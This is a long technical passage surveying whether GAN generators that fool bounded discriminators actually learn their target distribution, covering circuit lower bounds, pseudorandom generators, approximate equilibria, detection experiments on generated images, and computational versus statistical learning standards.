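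Real-valued outputs do, in one sense, make lower bounds easier to prove. Krishnan and Mossel consider the product of the square roots of a subset of the first n primes, where the n input bits select the subset. A ReLU network of constant width and depth n + 1 computes this function exactly. Krishnan and Mossel prove without assumptions that a network of width w and depth D can do so only if w^D is at least of order 2^n. Yet a polynomial-size TC0 circuit computes the first N binary digits of the result for any polynomial N. The hardness therefore lies entirely in later digits, which are so small that they hardly affect an average score. For networks whose output is thresholded to a single bit, Krishnan and Mossel prove a barrier much like the one for generators. Showing that such networks need more than constant depth to compute an explicit function at polynomial width and precision would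 place that function outside TC0.

### From hard functions to generators

Lower bounds can also produce generators. Nisan and Wigderson's construction takes a function g on ℓ bits that is hard to compute on average, and d sets of ℓ seed positions each, where any two sets share at most a positions. The i-th output is g applied to the seed bits in the i-th set. Goldreich's construction has a similar form, but here ℓ grows with the seed length, and the generator is allowed to run longer than the tests it has to fool.

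1. Suppose a circuit distinguishes the d outputs from random bits with advantage ε. Replace the random bits with generator outputs one at a time. Some replacement changes the circuit's acceptance probability by at least ε/d, so one can use the circuit to predict some output from the earlier ones with probability at least ½ + ε/d.
2. Fix the seed bits outside that output's set at the values that make the prediction best. Each earlier output now depends on at most a of the remaining bits, so a table with 2^a entries replaces it.
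3. The distinguishing circuit and the tables together compute g with probability at least ½ + ε/d. Their combined size is about the size of the circuit plus d·2^a. If g is too hard for circuits of that size, the distinguishing circuit cannot exist.

The tables add only a constant to the depth, so the argument works within TC0. An explicit function with which every polynomial-size TC0 circuit has negligible correlation would therefore give a generator that fools TC0. By Maass's conversion, the generator would also fool ReLU networks of constant depth and polynomial size, once we turn the score into threshold tests as in the proof for local PRGs. So at polynomial size, finding explicit generators is nearly equivalent to finding explicit hard functions. The equivalence is inexact because the construction needs a function that is hard on uniform inputs, while the hard function from Chen and colleagues'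 theorem may be hard only on a mixture of generated and uniform strings. Computing that function may also take more than polynomial time.

The known bound for parity is far too weak for this construction. To fit d > s sets into s seed positions with overlaps of at most a, the set size ℓ can be at most about √(a·s). A test that reads all d outputs therefore has size at least d, which is more than about ℓ²/a. So g has to be hard for circuits of nearly quadratic size for the generator to output even one bit more than its seed, but parity on ℓ bits is known to be hard only for circuits with ℓ^(1+c^(−D)) wires. The correlation bound for parity, ℓ^(−ε_D), is also much larger than the required ε/d.

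### Lower bounds from faster satisfiability algorithms

In 2010, Ryan Williams found a different way to prove circuit lower bounds, using algorithms that decide whether a circuit ever outputs 1. Refuting the Exponential Time Hypothesis would give a new algorithm of this type for formulas. That would imply a circuit lower bound, but not one that helps here.

Suppose every function in E^NP had circuits with order n gates. Take a problem that needs nondeterministic time of about 2^n, which exists by a standard hierarchy theorem. One can write an instance of it as a 3-SAT formula with about 2^n clauses. If the formula has a solution, a function in E^NP gives the bits of the first one, so a circuit W of linear size computes them. To decide the instance quickly, a nondeterministic algorithm guesses W and builds a second circuit that takes a clause number i, works out the i-th clause, uses W to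 look up the values of its three variables and outputs 1 if the clause fails. W describes a solution exactly when this second circuit never outputs 1. Jahanjou, Miles and Viola showed how to arrange the formula so that each bit of the i-th clause depends on a constant number of bits of i, which keeps the second circuit linear in size.

Adding one variable per gate turns the second circuit into a 3-SAT formula on order n variables. The deterministic algorithm in Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) decides whether this formula is satisfiable in time 2^o(n). The original problem would then take far less than 2^n nondeterministic time, which contradicts the hierarchy theorem. So some function in E^NP has no linear-size circuits. With the running time of OpenAI's algorithm, the same calculation gives a lower bound of order n·√log n/log log n gates.

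For threshold circuits of any fixed depth this adds nothing, since the n^(1+c^(−D)) bound eventually exceeds n·√log n and holds for parity, a far simpler function. The new algorithm also cannot handle larger threshold circuits directly, because turning a circuit with n^1.1 wires into a 3-SAT formula takes at least order n^1.1 variables, and running the algorithm on that formula takes longer than trying all 2^n inputs. Computational Complexity (28 October 2026) reports the same obstacle for Subset Sum and Travelling Salesman, where the translation to 3-SAT adds so many variables that the refutation gives no faster algorithm. Of the consequences it describes, the closest to a circuit bound is Bernardo Subercaseaux's observation that deterministic machines can simulate T steps of a nondeterministic multitape machine in time 2^O(T·(log log T)³/√log T).

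Algorithms for threshold circuits themselves are more promising. Chen, Tal and Wang obtained their depth-2 bound by designing such an algorithm. Chen's 2018 paper shows that a slightly faster algorithm for a simple geometric problem would prove that NEXP has no polynomial-size threshold circuits of depth 2. The problem is to find the two points that are furthest apart among n points in a space whose dimension is polylogarithmic in n. Comparing all pairs takes about n² steps, and the new algorithm would have to be faster by a factor larger than every fixed power of log n.

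## What a fooling generator means for GAN equilibrium and training

If a generator fools every available discriminator, GAN training can stop there even though the generator's output is far from the target. When the discriminator scores all samples alike, such a generator is almost as stable as one that reproduces the target exactly. Training may never reach such a generator, however, and a freshly trained network can easily detect the generators that researchers have tested.

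### Fooling is an approximate equilibrium

In the Wasserstein form of the game, the payoff is

V(G, f) = E[f(x)] − E[f(G(z))].

The discriminator f is chosen to raise V, and the generator G is chosen to lower it. A pair (f, G) is an ε-approximate equilibrium if changing either network alone can improve that network's payoff by at most ε. When ε = 0, the pair is a Nash equilibrium.

Suppose G fools every discriminator in the class to within ε, and let f₀ be a network whose weights are all zero, so that it gives every sample the same score. Then V(G, f₀) = 0. If the discriminator switches to any other f in the class, V is at most ε, because no discriminator in the class has an advantage greater than ε against G. If the generator switches to any other G′, V stays at 0, because f₀ still scores all samples equally. So G and f₀ form an ε-approximate equilibrium.

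The same argument with ε = 0 applies to the generator H that produces the target exactly. *GANs May Have No Nash Equilibria* (Farnia and Ozdaglar, 2020) proves this version for Wasserstein GANs and for a family of losses that includes the original GAN loss. If the discriminators in the coin example are affine, the generator that always outputs 0 also forms an exact equilibrium with a constant score, although its W1 distance from the coin is 1.

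The population minimax optimum is the lowest value that any generator can achieve for the maximum of V over f. This maximum is 0 for H, which is the lowest possible, and at most ε for G, so no change to G's weights can lower its worst-case objective by more than ε. Both generators can belong to the same class, since G can receive as many seed signs as H and leave most of them unused. Even provably reaching the optimum up to ε in training would therefore not guarantee that the output is close to the target in W1.

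When a fooling generator is paired with a constant discriminator, gradient steps computed on the true distributions barely change either network. The generator gets no gradient because the discriminator's output is constant. If that output is constant because the discriminator's last-layer weights are all zero, the gradient for each of those weights is the difference between one hidden unit's average output on real data and on generated data. Each hidden unit is itself a small ReLU network, so this difference is negligible if the generator fools all polynomial-size ReLU networks.

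The original GAN loss leads to the same conclusion. Its discriminator D is the sigmoid of a network's output f, and the constant discriminator ½ gives a value of −log 4. No discriminator does better against H, because log D + log(1 − D) never exceeds −log 4. A discriminator can do better against G only if the average of log(1 − D) differs between generated and real data. This function equals −log(1 + e^f), which is smooth, and about 35 extra ReLU units approximate it within 0.001. The possible gain is therefore almost exactly the advantage of a slightly larger network, which G also fools.

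### Discriminators that judge several samples

The packed discriminator in *PacGAN* takes t samples, either all real or all generated, and classifies them together. In practice, t = 2 or 3 already gave good results.

To see why this helps, suppose one generator never produces a tenth of the target's mass and covers the rest evenly. A second covers the whole target, but puts 60% of its output on one half and 40% on the other. The best test on single samples has an advantage of 0.1 against either generator. On pairs, the best test has an advantage of 0.19 against the generator with the gap, but only 0.11 against the uneven one. Judging pairs therefore penalises missing data more heavily than uneven coverage.

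Packing can multiply the advantage by at most t, however, which isn't enough to expose a pseudorandom generator. Let f be a packed discriminator with advantage α, and let A_i be its average score when the first i samples are real and the other t − i are generated. Then

A_t − A_0 = (A_1 − A_0) + (A_2 − A_1) + … + (A_t − A_(t−1)).

The left side has magnitude α, so at least one of the t terms has magnitude α/t or more. In that term, the two averages differ only in whether sample i is real or generated. The other samples are independent of sample i, so one can fix them at values that keep the difference at least α/t. This gives a discriminator of a single sample with an advantage of at least α/t.

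This discriminator is no larger than f. The first layer multiplies each sample by some weights and adds the results, so the fixed samples only add to that layer's constant vector. Depth and the number of hidden units stay the same, and the Lipschitz constant doesn't increase. The constants may need more digits, but only polynomially many. In a fully connected PacGAN, this discriminator has the same architecture as the ordinary discriminator before packing.

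If G fools single-sample discriminators within ε, it fools packed discriminators, which take t samples at once, within t·ε. When ε is negligible and t is polynomial, t·ε is negligible too. The argument covers any discriminator that compares samples across a batch, and it also covers *ComGAN* (2023), whose discriminator receives one real and one generated sample and classifies their order. Replacing the two samples one at a time turns one order into the other, so an advantage of α at classifying the order gives a single-sample advantage of at least α/2.

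*ComGAN* also proves that, for the original loss, the optimal packed discriminator adds the optimal single-sample scores and applies the sigmoid to the sum. An unlimited discriminator can compute those scores, but a polynomial-size network that cannot compute a useful score for one sample gains nothing by adding its scores for several.

The bound is consistent with the birthday-paradox test, which detects a memorising generator by finding repeated outputs. For the generator with a billion stored samples, ε was 0.1 and a repeat became likely after about 39,000 outputs. With t = 39,000, the bound t·ε is 3,900, which is too large to rule anything out. The local generator with a 50-sign seed would need about 40 million outputs before a repeat became likely, and this number grows exponentially with the seed length.

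### Games with and without an equilibrium

Game theory does not guarantee an equilibrium for most GANs, because they use a single generator and a single discriminator. Von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees one if each player can choose its strategy at random, but without randomisation a game may have no equilibrium, as in rock-paper-scissors.

Arora and colleagues proved that a uniform mixture of about p·log(p)/ε² generators, together with the constant discriminator ½, is an ε-approximate equilibrium when the discriminators have p parameters and the available generators can each concentrate their output near any chosen point. Adding one layer that selects a component at random combines the mixture into a single network with about p²·log(p)/ε² parameters, so no randomised strategy is necessary.

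The theorem holds for every target, but it is not evidence that the generator learns the target. The proof constructs a mixture whose components each sit near one random point of the target, so the resulting equilibrium again uses the memorising generator.

The theorem inspired a practical method, MIX+GAN, which trains up to about five generators and five discriminators together. It also learns weights that set how often each one is used, and an added term keeps these weights from shrinking to zero. The table shows CIFAR-10 results by Inception score, which uses a classifier's predictions to rate the quality and variety of images.

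| Model | Inception score |
|---|---|
| DCGAN | 7.16 |
| DCGAN with five times the parameters | 7.34 |
| MIX+DCGAN, five components | 7.72 |
| Wasserstein GAN | 3.82 |
| MIX+Wasserstein GAN, five components | 4.04 |
| Real images | 11.24 |

The larger DCGAN is a fair control because it had about as many parameters as the mixture and was tested with 27 settings. The mixture's gain therefore comes from more than size. But the mixture has only five components, and the theorem would require about a billion for a million-parameter discriminator. In the 2017 birthday-paradox test on faces, MIX+DCGAN also produced duplicates at the same batch size as a single DCGAN.

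An equilibrium can fail to exist when no available generator comes close to fooling the discriminators. Farnia and Ozdaglar prove that there is no equilibrium for Gaussian data and a linear generator that cannot spread its output widely enough. In one dimension, for example, let the data have mean 0 and standard deviation 2, and let the generator output w·z + u for standard Gaussian z, with w between −1 and 1. The generator is closest to the data in W1 at w = 1 and u = 0. The best discriminator with Lipschitz constant 1 is then |x|, because the data lie further from 0 on average, and V is about 0.8. If this discriminator stays fixed, the generator can lower V by moving away from the data. At u = 10, its samples score about 10 on average and V drops to about −8.4. The discriminator would then change to penalise large x, which would drive the generator back.

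If the generator is instead forced to be wider than the data, the best discriminator is −|x|, and moving away from the closest generator only increases the generator's loss. The closest generator and its best discriminator then form an equilibrium. So the absence of a perfect generator does not by itself determine whether an equilibrium exists.

Farnia and Ozdaglar also tested whether trained GANs end at an equilibrium. They trained three standard types on handwritten digits and on faces for 200,000 generator steps, then froze the discriminator and trained the generator for another 10,000 steps. At an equilibrium, this extra training could not have lowered the objective. In all six cases the objective fell quickly, and the images lost their quality. These networks had evidently not settled at the kind of equilibrium that a fooling generator forms with a constant discriminator, because the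 generator cannot lower the objective against a constant discriminator. The experiment does not measure how good the generators were, because even a perfect generator can lower the objective against a frozen discriminator that is not constant.

Farnia and Ozdaglar therefore propose a weaker notion, the *proximal equilibrium*. When the generator considers a change, the discriminator may respond, but it incurs a penalty of λ/2 times the squared distance it moves. *On Characterizing GAN Convergence Through Proximal Duality Gap* (2021) explains that a very large λ gives the Nash equilibrium, while λ = 0 gives a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the generator moves first and the discriminator responds freely. A Stackelberg equilibrium exists under mild continuity conditions. When Farnia and Ozdaglar repeated the freezing experiment with λ = 0.1, the objective and the images changed little in most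 cases. Training on the penalised objective also raised the Inception score of a small Wasserstein GAN from 4.16 to 4.56.

Proximal equilibrium may describe real training better, but it does not exclude fooling generators. A fooling generator paired with a constant discriminator is a proximal equilibrium within ε for every λ. The discriminator can always stay unchanged, so no other generator can bring the penalised objective below 0.

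### What gradient training provably learns

The main reply to these arguments is that a fooling generator may exist without training ever finding it. Chen and colleagues accept this, and suggest that training may have a regularising effect that keeps it away from such generators. They add that proving this would be one way around their theorem. Arora and colleagues likewise note that their own result, the existence of an equilibrium, doesn't imply that backpropagation finds it.

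*SGD Learns One-Layer Networks in WGANs* (Lei, Lee and colleagues, 2019) shows that deciding whether a stationary point exists is NP-hard, even for simple minimax problems built from ReLUs. Positive results therefore need assumptions about the target and the networks.

Lei and colleagues obtain one for generators of the form φ(Az), where z is Gaussian noise, A is a matrix and φ is an activation function applied to each coordinate. The target distribution comes from a generator of the same form with an unknown matrix A*. Their discriminator is the quadratic function xᵀVx, with a penalty of half the sum of the squared entries of V. For a fixed generator, each entry V_ij of the best V is the difference between the real and generated averages of x_i·x_j. The generator then minimises half the sum of the squares of these differences.

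For leaky ReLU, tanh and sigmoid activations, matching all the averages of x_i·x_j determines AAᵀ once a simpler discriminator has learned the lengths of A's rows. AAᵀ then determines the generator's distribution. The objective is not convex in A, but Lei and colleagues prove that if the generator has as many noise coordinates as outputs, every point where gradient training can settle is a global optimum. If the activation is also smooth, about d⁵/ε² samples are enough to recover AAᵀ to within order ε. For d = 100 and ε = 0.1, with constants set to 1, that is 10¹² samples.

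The quadratic discriminator is very weak, and it succeeds only because the family of generators is narrow. Against the toy generator that outputs two random signs and their product, every quadratic discriminator has zero advantage, because any two of the outputs are independent. Adding a second layer to the generator is enough to lose the guarantee.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2021), in *Forward Super-Resolution*, prove a result for deeper generators. They assume that an unknown ReLU network of constant depth generates the data, and that a linear map turns each hidden layer's output into a version of the same image, with the resolution increasing from layer to layer. They also assume that only a few hidden units are active in any patch of the image, and that any given pair or triple of units is rarely active together. Patches may depend on each other in any way, so the images can have complicated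 global structure.

Their algorithm learns the layers in order, from the coarsest resolution to the finest. With time and samples polynomial in d/ε, it finds a generator whose output is almost always within ε of the true network's output on the same noise, up to a rotation of that noise. Pairing the outputs this way bounds the Wasserstein distance between the two output distributions by about ε. The training procedure therefore doesn't end at a fooling generator, though such generators may well exist for some of these targets too.

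Unlike ordinary GAN training, the algorithm needs every training image at every resolution, initializes the output layers from a direct calculation on the covariance of image patches, and uses different discriminators at different stages. Allen-Zhu and Li describe the use of one discriminator throughout as an important open problem. They checked some assumptions on a DCGAN trained on photographs of churches, and its hidden units became sparsely active even though the training was not designed to encourage this. The sparsity condition excludes data that look like random signs, because a unit that computes one of two equally likely signs is active about half the time.

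Other proofs cover only training that starts near an equilibrium. The 2025 paper that introduced R3GAN, the model that produced all 1,000 digit combinations on StackedMNIST, proves this kind of local convergence for its loss. The loss compares real and generated samples in pairs and penalises steep discriminators. Lei and colleagues note that the local convergence results before their own work don't guarantee that the generator learns the real distribution. Training must first get close to the right equilibrium, and no theorem shows that it does so for the deep networks used in practice.

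### Do trained generators fool trained networks?

In *The Search for Statistical Indistinguishability Between Real and Fake Images*, Rafi, Rosa and colleagues (October 2026) ran a direct test by training new classifiers from scratch to separate real from generated images, using equal numbers of each. If a classifier scores 1 for "real" and 0 for "generated", accuracy a on such a balanced set gives an advantage of 2a − 1.

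At or near full detail, the classifiers were almost always right. The researchers then removed detail from both kinds of image, for example by blurring, cropping or shrinking them, and trained new classifiers on the result. The table gives the best reported accuracy after shrinking the images to 16 × 16 pixels, 4 × 4 pixels or a single pixel. The faces were originally 64 × 64 for DCGAN and 256 × 256 for the others, and the ImageNet comparison also used 256 × 256.

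| Generator | Real images | 16 × 16 | 4 × 4 | One pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCGAN | CelebA faces | 99.8% | 90.5% | 54.1% |
| StyleGAN2 | FFHQ faces | 86.2% | 58.4% | 52.6% |
| VD VAE (variational autoencoder) | FFHQ faces | 91.9% | 69.3% | 57.0% |
| Latent diffusion | FFHQ faces | 73.7% | 58.1% | 54.7% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | ImageNet photographs | 91.1% | 80.9% | 68.6% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | ImageNet photographs | 89.7% | 80.2% | 67.8% |
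| Wukong | ImageNet photographs | 90.9% | 81.1% | 66.7% |
| Midjourney | ImageNet photographs | 78.4% | 69.1% | 58.7% |

Rafi and colleagues treat 50–55% accuracy as chance. By that standard, most of the generators remain detectable even when each image is a single pixel. The FFHQ test set had 28,000 images, so random fluctuations are only about 0.3 percentage points, and even StyleGAN2's 52.6% reflects a real difference. Removing colour and texture did not hide the differences either. Classifiers correctly identified 75–78% of the FFHQ images from the positions of 68 facial landmarks alone, and at least 91.7% from outlines.

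The classifiers were not large (the one for the ImageNet comparison had 134,057 parameters), so the generators are far from fooling even modest networks, let alone all networks of polynomial size. Arora and colleagues observed that the discriminator usually does little better than guessing by the end of GAN training. The new results suggest that such a discriminator is far from the best of its size. During training, the discriminator has to follow a generator that keeps changing, whereas the classifiers faced a fixed one. DCGAN and StyleGAN2 therefore failed because training stopped well short of the minimax optimum, and their failure doesn't show what reaching the optimum would guarantee.

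The comparison with ImageNet is weaker evidence than the one with faces. StyleGAN2 was trained on FFHQ itself, but the text-to-image models were trained on other collections and prompted only with the names of ImageNet's classes. Some of the difference between real and generated images may therefore come from differences between the collections. The ImageNet photographs had also been JPEG-compressed. Rafi and colleagues cropped them to squares and saved everything in one lossless format, which does not undo the earlier compression. Traces of that compression could help a classifier at full size, though hardly at 4 × 4 pixels. The study covers no generator from 2025 or 2026.

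Classifiers can also reach high accuracy on two distributions that are close in W1. As a check on their method, Rafi and colleagues altered real handwritten digits almost invisibly, in one case with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.0008 per pixel. Classifiers still separated altered from unaltered digits more than 90% of the time. A digit has 784 pixels, so this noise moves it by about 0.02, and W1 is at most that distance. A score that differs by 0.8 on average between distributions this close must have a Lipschitz constant of at least about 36. The fooling generator has the opposite combination, a large W1 and almost no advantage for any network of bounded size. In Chen and colleagues' experiment with 200 signs, trained networks failed to detect its output.

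### Adversarial losses in current systems

Diffusion models have replaced GANs for most image generation, but adversarial training is still used. R3GAN shows that a GAN on its own can still be competitive on standard benchmarks. More often, a discriminator now supplies one term in a larger loss. Developers use it to distil a diffusion model into a faster one that generates images in a few steps instead of many. They also typically use a discriminator to train the autoencoder in a latent diffusion model, which translates between images and a compressed code.

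The other terms in the loss can guarantee a small W1 even when the discriminator can be fooled. In an autoencoder, moving every real image to its own reconstruction is one way of turning the real distribution into the reconstructed one, so W1 between them is at most the average reconstruction error. The same argument applies to distillation if the loss compares the fast and slow models' outputs for the same noise. A small average difference on fresh noise then proves that the two models are close in W1, whether or not the generator fools the discriminator. Methods that match only the overall distribution of outputs have no such pairing, so when their discriminator finds no difference, W1 is as uncertain as in an ordinary GAN.

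## Learning a distribution or passing every feasible test

A generator's output may be far from the target distribution in W1 even when no available discriminator distinguishes the two. Whether this counts as a failure depends on the standard used to judge the generator. A statistical standard requires the two distributions to be close in a distance such as W1 or total variation, while a computational standard requires that no test in some class with bounded computational resources distinguish them with advantage above ε.

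Total variation is the most demanding of these. If two distributions are within ε of each other in total variation, no test can distinguish them with an advantage above ε. W1 limits the advantage only for tests with a bounded slope, so a small W1 doesn't guarantee that a model passes other tests. For example, classifiers easily detected Rafi and colleagues' nearly invisible changes to handwritten digits.

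### The case for bounded tests

Chen and colleagues end their paper by suggesting that statistical learning may be "too strong of a goal". The people who look at a GAN's output have limited computing power, and the programs that process it presumably run in polynomial time. If no polynomial-time test can distinguish the output from real data, it should serve those people and programs as well as real data would.

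Treating a whole application as a test makes this argument exact. Suppose someone trains a classifier on t generated images and checks whether its accuracy on real photographs exceeds 90%. The training and the check form a single computation that ends in a yes or a no. Replacing the generated images with real ones, one at a time, changes the probability of a yes by at most t·ε, by the same argument as for packed discriminators. With a million images and ε = 10^(−12), the change is at most one in a million. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, give the example of quicksort, a sorting algorithm that makes random choices. It must run about as fast with pseudorandom numbers as with truly random ones, because otherwise its running time would distinguish the two.

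The argument requires the generator to fool tests as large as the whole application. Training a classifier takes far more computation than evaluating a million-parameter discriminator once. If a generator fools only discriminators of that size, as the memorising generator does, there is therefore no guarantee about how a classifier trained on its output will perform.

### Entropy, rare events and future tests

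A generator with a 50-sign seed has at most 50 bits of entropy, while the uniform distribution on 200 signs has 200. If the generator is pseudorandom, the shortfall does not noticeably harm any feasible use of its samples, unless that use involves the seed. Someone who can try every seed, or who obtains the right one, can recognise the output, which is why cryptographers worry about seed length.

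The computational standard also doesn't require accepting a low-entropy generator. One could choose the highest-entropy distribution that passes a given set of tests. The target itself passes, so this distribution has at least as much entropy as the target. But sampling from it may take exponential time.

Rare events are a more practical worry, because if ε is 0.001, a generator can pass every test and still never produce an event that has probability 0.0005 in the real data. Using synthetic data to study rare failures therefore requires a much smaller ε. A negligible ε would be enough for every event that a polynomial-size test can recognise and whose probability is at least one over a polynomial.

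Tests also improve after a generator has passed them. Faster computers are the smaller problem, because a pseudorandom generator with a long enough seed fools discriminators of any polynomial size. Better algorithms are harder to plan for because they can appear suddenly. Closeness in total variation would protect against both.

Finally, success is hard to certify under either standard. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the circuit barrier creates natural complexity-theoretic obstacles to their proposed goal. The statistical standard is no easier to check from samples. Deciding whether strings of d bits are uniform or far from uniform in total variation takes on the order of 2^(d/2) samples, or about 10^30 for d = 200.

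### Models that pass a chosen class of tests

The problem becomes manageable if one fixes a class of tests that an algorithm can search. Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome Indistinguishability*, developed this idea for predictors, which assign each individual x a probability p(x) that some event will happen. Let p*(x) be the true probability. *Metric Entropy Duality and the Sample Complexity of Outcome Indistinguishability* (2022) describes the simplest version of the test. One draws a random individual x, then draws an outcome that is 1 with probability p*(x) or with probability p(x), and gives the individual and the outcome to a distinguisher D. The predictor is outcome indistinguishable for a class of distinguishers if, for every D in the class,

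|P[D(x, o*) = 1] − P[D(x, o) = 1]| ≤ ε,

where o* is the true outcome and o the simulated one. Stricter versions give the distinguisher more access to the predictor. Dwork and colleagues construct predictors that satisfy every version, and prove lower bounds on how complex the predictor must be for the stricter ones.

A predictor can meet this definition and still be badly wrong about every individual. Suppose a pseudorandom function fixes each person's outcome in advance, so that p*(x) is always 0 or 1. A predictor that assigns probability ½ to everyone is off by ½ each time, but no polynomial-time distinguisher without the function's key can distinguish its simulated outcomes from the real ones. Here the model has more entropy than reality, whereas a GAN generator that fools its discriminators has less.

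*Generative Models of Huge Objects* (Hu, Livni-Navon and Reingold, 2023) uses a known construction of such predictors for the case where a fixed but unknown function f* determines the outcomes. A simple version goes as follows.

1. Start with p(x) = ½ for every x.
2. An auditor searches for a function g, with values between −1 and 1, whose average product with the error f* − p is at least γ.
3. If the auditor finds one, add γ·g to p and clip the result to the range from 0 to 1. Then search again.
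4. If it finds none, stop.

Each update lowers the average squared error by at least γ². The error starts at ¼, so there are at most 1/(4γ²) updates. For γ = 0.1 the limit is 25, regardless of how many individuals or tests there are.

The loop resembles GAN training, with the auditor as the discriminator. But every successful test becomes a permanent part of the model, so the process can't cycle as GAN training can.

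The reply to the certification problem depends on an auditor that reliably finds a failed test whenever there is one. Hu and colleagues prove that some requirement of this kind is unavoidable, because an indistinguishable model can be learned efficiently only if the class of tests is efficiently learnable. Nobody knows an efficient auditor for all ReLU networks of polynomial size, so the reply works for linear functions or small decision trees, but not for the discriminators in the GAN theorem.

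The model is also larger than the tests, because it contains up to 1/(4γ²) of them. Hu and colleagues show that the model generally has to be at least comparable in complexity to the distinguishers. Suppose a large circuit computes a function f* that smaller circuits can't predict better than chance. A large distinguisher can compute f*(x) and compare it with the outcome, so it accepts the real data every time and a small model's output only about half the time. The local PRG avoids this problem because its target is known and has no such hidden pattern.

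### Generating text and weather without a true distribution

Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Defensive Generation*, drop the assumption that there is a true distribution at all. In each round t, the algorithm receives some features x_t and announces a distribution μ_t over possible outcomes. Nature then reveals the outcome y_t, which an adversary may have chosen. The algorithm succeeds if, for every test f in the class, the total

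|Σ f(x_t, p_t, y_t) − Σ E[f(x_t, p_t, ỹ_t)]|

grows more slowly than the number of rounds T. Here ỹ_t is a random draw from μ_t, and p_t is a summary of μ_t, such as its mean. (If the algorithm chooses p_t at random, one averages over that choice too.)

Farina and Perdomo's main theorem gives an algorithm for which the total grows at most like √T, so the average gap shrinks like 1/√T. The class of tests can be infinite, and may contain every function that is linear in a fixed, possibly infinite list of features. The bound is proportional to the size of the coefficients. The computing time in round t grows like log t times a polynomial in the dimension of the outcomes. They believe the algorithm is the first efficient online method to handle infinite classes of tests for outcomes more complex than yes or no.

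For text, the features could be a frozen language model's representation of the words so far, and the outcome would be the next token. If the features and the test's coefficients both have length at most 1, the average gap over T tokens is at most 4/√T. For 160,000 tokens, that is at most 0.01, regardless of how the text was produced.

In another example, the algorithm forecasts rainfall in all 50 US states every day, and the tests check whether the means and the correlations between states are right. Each day's forecast is a distribution on just 51 points, so it has less than six bits of entropy, which illustrates the entropy objection. The forecast has only as much detail as the tests require, so it is not a reliable source for the probability of a simultaneous flood in ten states.

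Farina and Perdomo say that their method doesn't guarantee closeness in statistical distance. When an adversary chooses the data, there is no distribution to be close to, so only the computational standard still makes sense.

### Fooling tests without memorising

A generator can also pass a bounded class of tests by memorising a sample, but few people would call that learning. *Synthetic Data Generators* (Bousquet, Livni and Moran, 2019; first posted as *Passing Tests without Memorizing*) asked which classes of discriminators a generator can fool when the rules discourage copying.

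Bousquet and colleagues call a class of yes-or-no tests foolable if some algorithm, given a number of samples polynomial in 1/ε and 1/δ, outputs a distribution that fools the class within ε with probability at least 1 − δ, whatever the target distribution. Without further conditions, a class is foolable exactly when its VC dimension, the largest number of points its tests can label in every possible way, is finite. In that case, memorising samples is enough. They give the example of a jazz generator that has to satisfy every music expert in the world. If there are seven billion experts who each answer yes or no, then by a union bound, playing back about 1,400 stored tunes fools all of them within 0.1, with 99% probability.

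Their first restriction is differential privacy, which requires that changing one training example multiply the probability of any outcome by at most a constant factor, plus a negligible amount. They suggest reading this as a criterion of originality. A painter accused of copying a picture could answer that she might well have painted the same thing without having seen it. Their main theorem is that an algorithm can fool a class of tests under this restriction exactly when the class is privately and properly learnable, meaning that a differentially private algorithm can find a test in the class that classifies labelled examples almost as accurately as the best one.

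The other restriction, which is closer to a GAN, is that the generator never sees the data. It proposes a distribution, and a discriminator that is given the target either accepts the proposal or returns a test with advantage above ε. A generator can always get a distribution accepted within a number of rounds polynomial in 1/ε exactly when the class has finite Littlestone dimension, which is the number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best learner that predicts one label at a time.

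Finite Littlestone dimension is a stronger condition than finite VC dimension. Threshold tests on a line, which check whether x is at most some cutoff, have VC dimension 1 but infinite Littlestone dimension, because an adversary can force any number of mistakes by repeatedly choosing a point between the largest "yes" and the smallest "no" so far. A memoriser can easily fool these tests, but a generator that learns only from the discriminator's replies may need arbitrarily many rounds. Limited precision avoids this problem because it makes the class finite, and every finite class has finite Littlestone dimension.

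For strings of d signs, the generator can win with a simple strategy. It gives every string a weight and draws strings in proportion to their weights. After each lost round, it raises the weights of the strings that the discriminator's test accepts as real. By a standard bound for this method, the generator wins within d·ln 2/(2ε²) rounds, or about 6,900 for d = 200 and ε = 0.1. But for d = 200, the generator must store 2^200 weights. Bousquet and colleagues deliberately ignore computing time, and their general procedure is also inefficient. Their theorem therefore establishes what a generator could learn from a discriminator's feedback with unlimited computing time, but not what it can learn in a reasonable time.

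Both restrictions discourage copying, but neither brings the output closer to the target in W1 distance. The generator still succeeds if the tests cannot distinguish its output from the target.

### Properties that tests cannot enforce

Another way to strengthen the computational standard is to require certain properties outright. Goldreich, Goldwasser and Nussboim did this in 2010 for random objects too large to write down, such as a function with 2^64 inputs. A program implements such an object by computing any requested part of it from a short seed. They require the object to be indistinguishable from a uniformly random one of its kind and to be *truthful*, meaning that it has some global property exactly or almost exactly.

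Hu and colleagues explain the distinction with permutations. A test is unlikely to tell a pseudorandom function on 64-bit strings from a random permutation until it finds two inputs with the same output, which takes about five billion queries. But the function still isn't a permutation, and a program that needs to invert it will fail. The central theorem of the 2010 work is that, if one-way functions exist, every efficient implementation that relies on unlimited random bits has an efficient replacement with a seed of polynomial length. Distinguishers of any chosen polynomial size have an advantage of at most ε in telling the two implementations apart, and the replacement is truthful if the original was.

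Goldreich, Goldwasser and Nussboim imitate a known distribution. Hu and colleagues imitate one unknown object, such as a particular social network, from random samples of it. They require each test to accept the real object and a random object from the model with probabilities that differ by at most ε. Their main positive result is that if the class of tests is efficiently learnable, an efficient algorithm can find an indistinguishable model of a 0/1-valued function that equals 1 on exactly k inputs. Every function the model produces also equals 1 on exactly k inputs.

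The auditor's predictor doesn't guarantee a total of exactly k ones, because it draws each value independently. If each of a million people has probability 0.001 of having graduated from some programme, the number of graduates varies between draws with a standard deviation of about 32. A test that examines one random person can't detect this variation. To fix the total at k, Hu and colleagues divide it among large groups of inputs, then among smaller ones. They find the final allocation by solving a game between a player who assigns the ones and a player who tries to distinguish them from the target.

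They also found a family of tests that no efficient learner can satisfy. Suppose each input has a test that checks the model's output against the unknown function's value at that input. A model that passes all of these tests must agree with the function almost everywhere, which requires learning exponentially many values.

Truthfulness resolves the objections about entropy and rare events only for properties that someone thought of in advance and knows how to build in. Such properties are hard to identify for photographs.

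### When statistical learning is feasible

The computational standard would matter less if one could usually reach the statistical one. Kalavasis, Li and Zampetakis (2026), in *PAC Learning to Sample*, study this for languages, by which they mean sets of strings of n signs. The set of valid Python programs is an example. The learner receives random strings from an unknown language L in some class and has to output a sampler G. The requirement is that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the training data,

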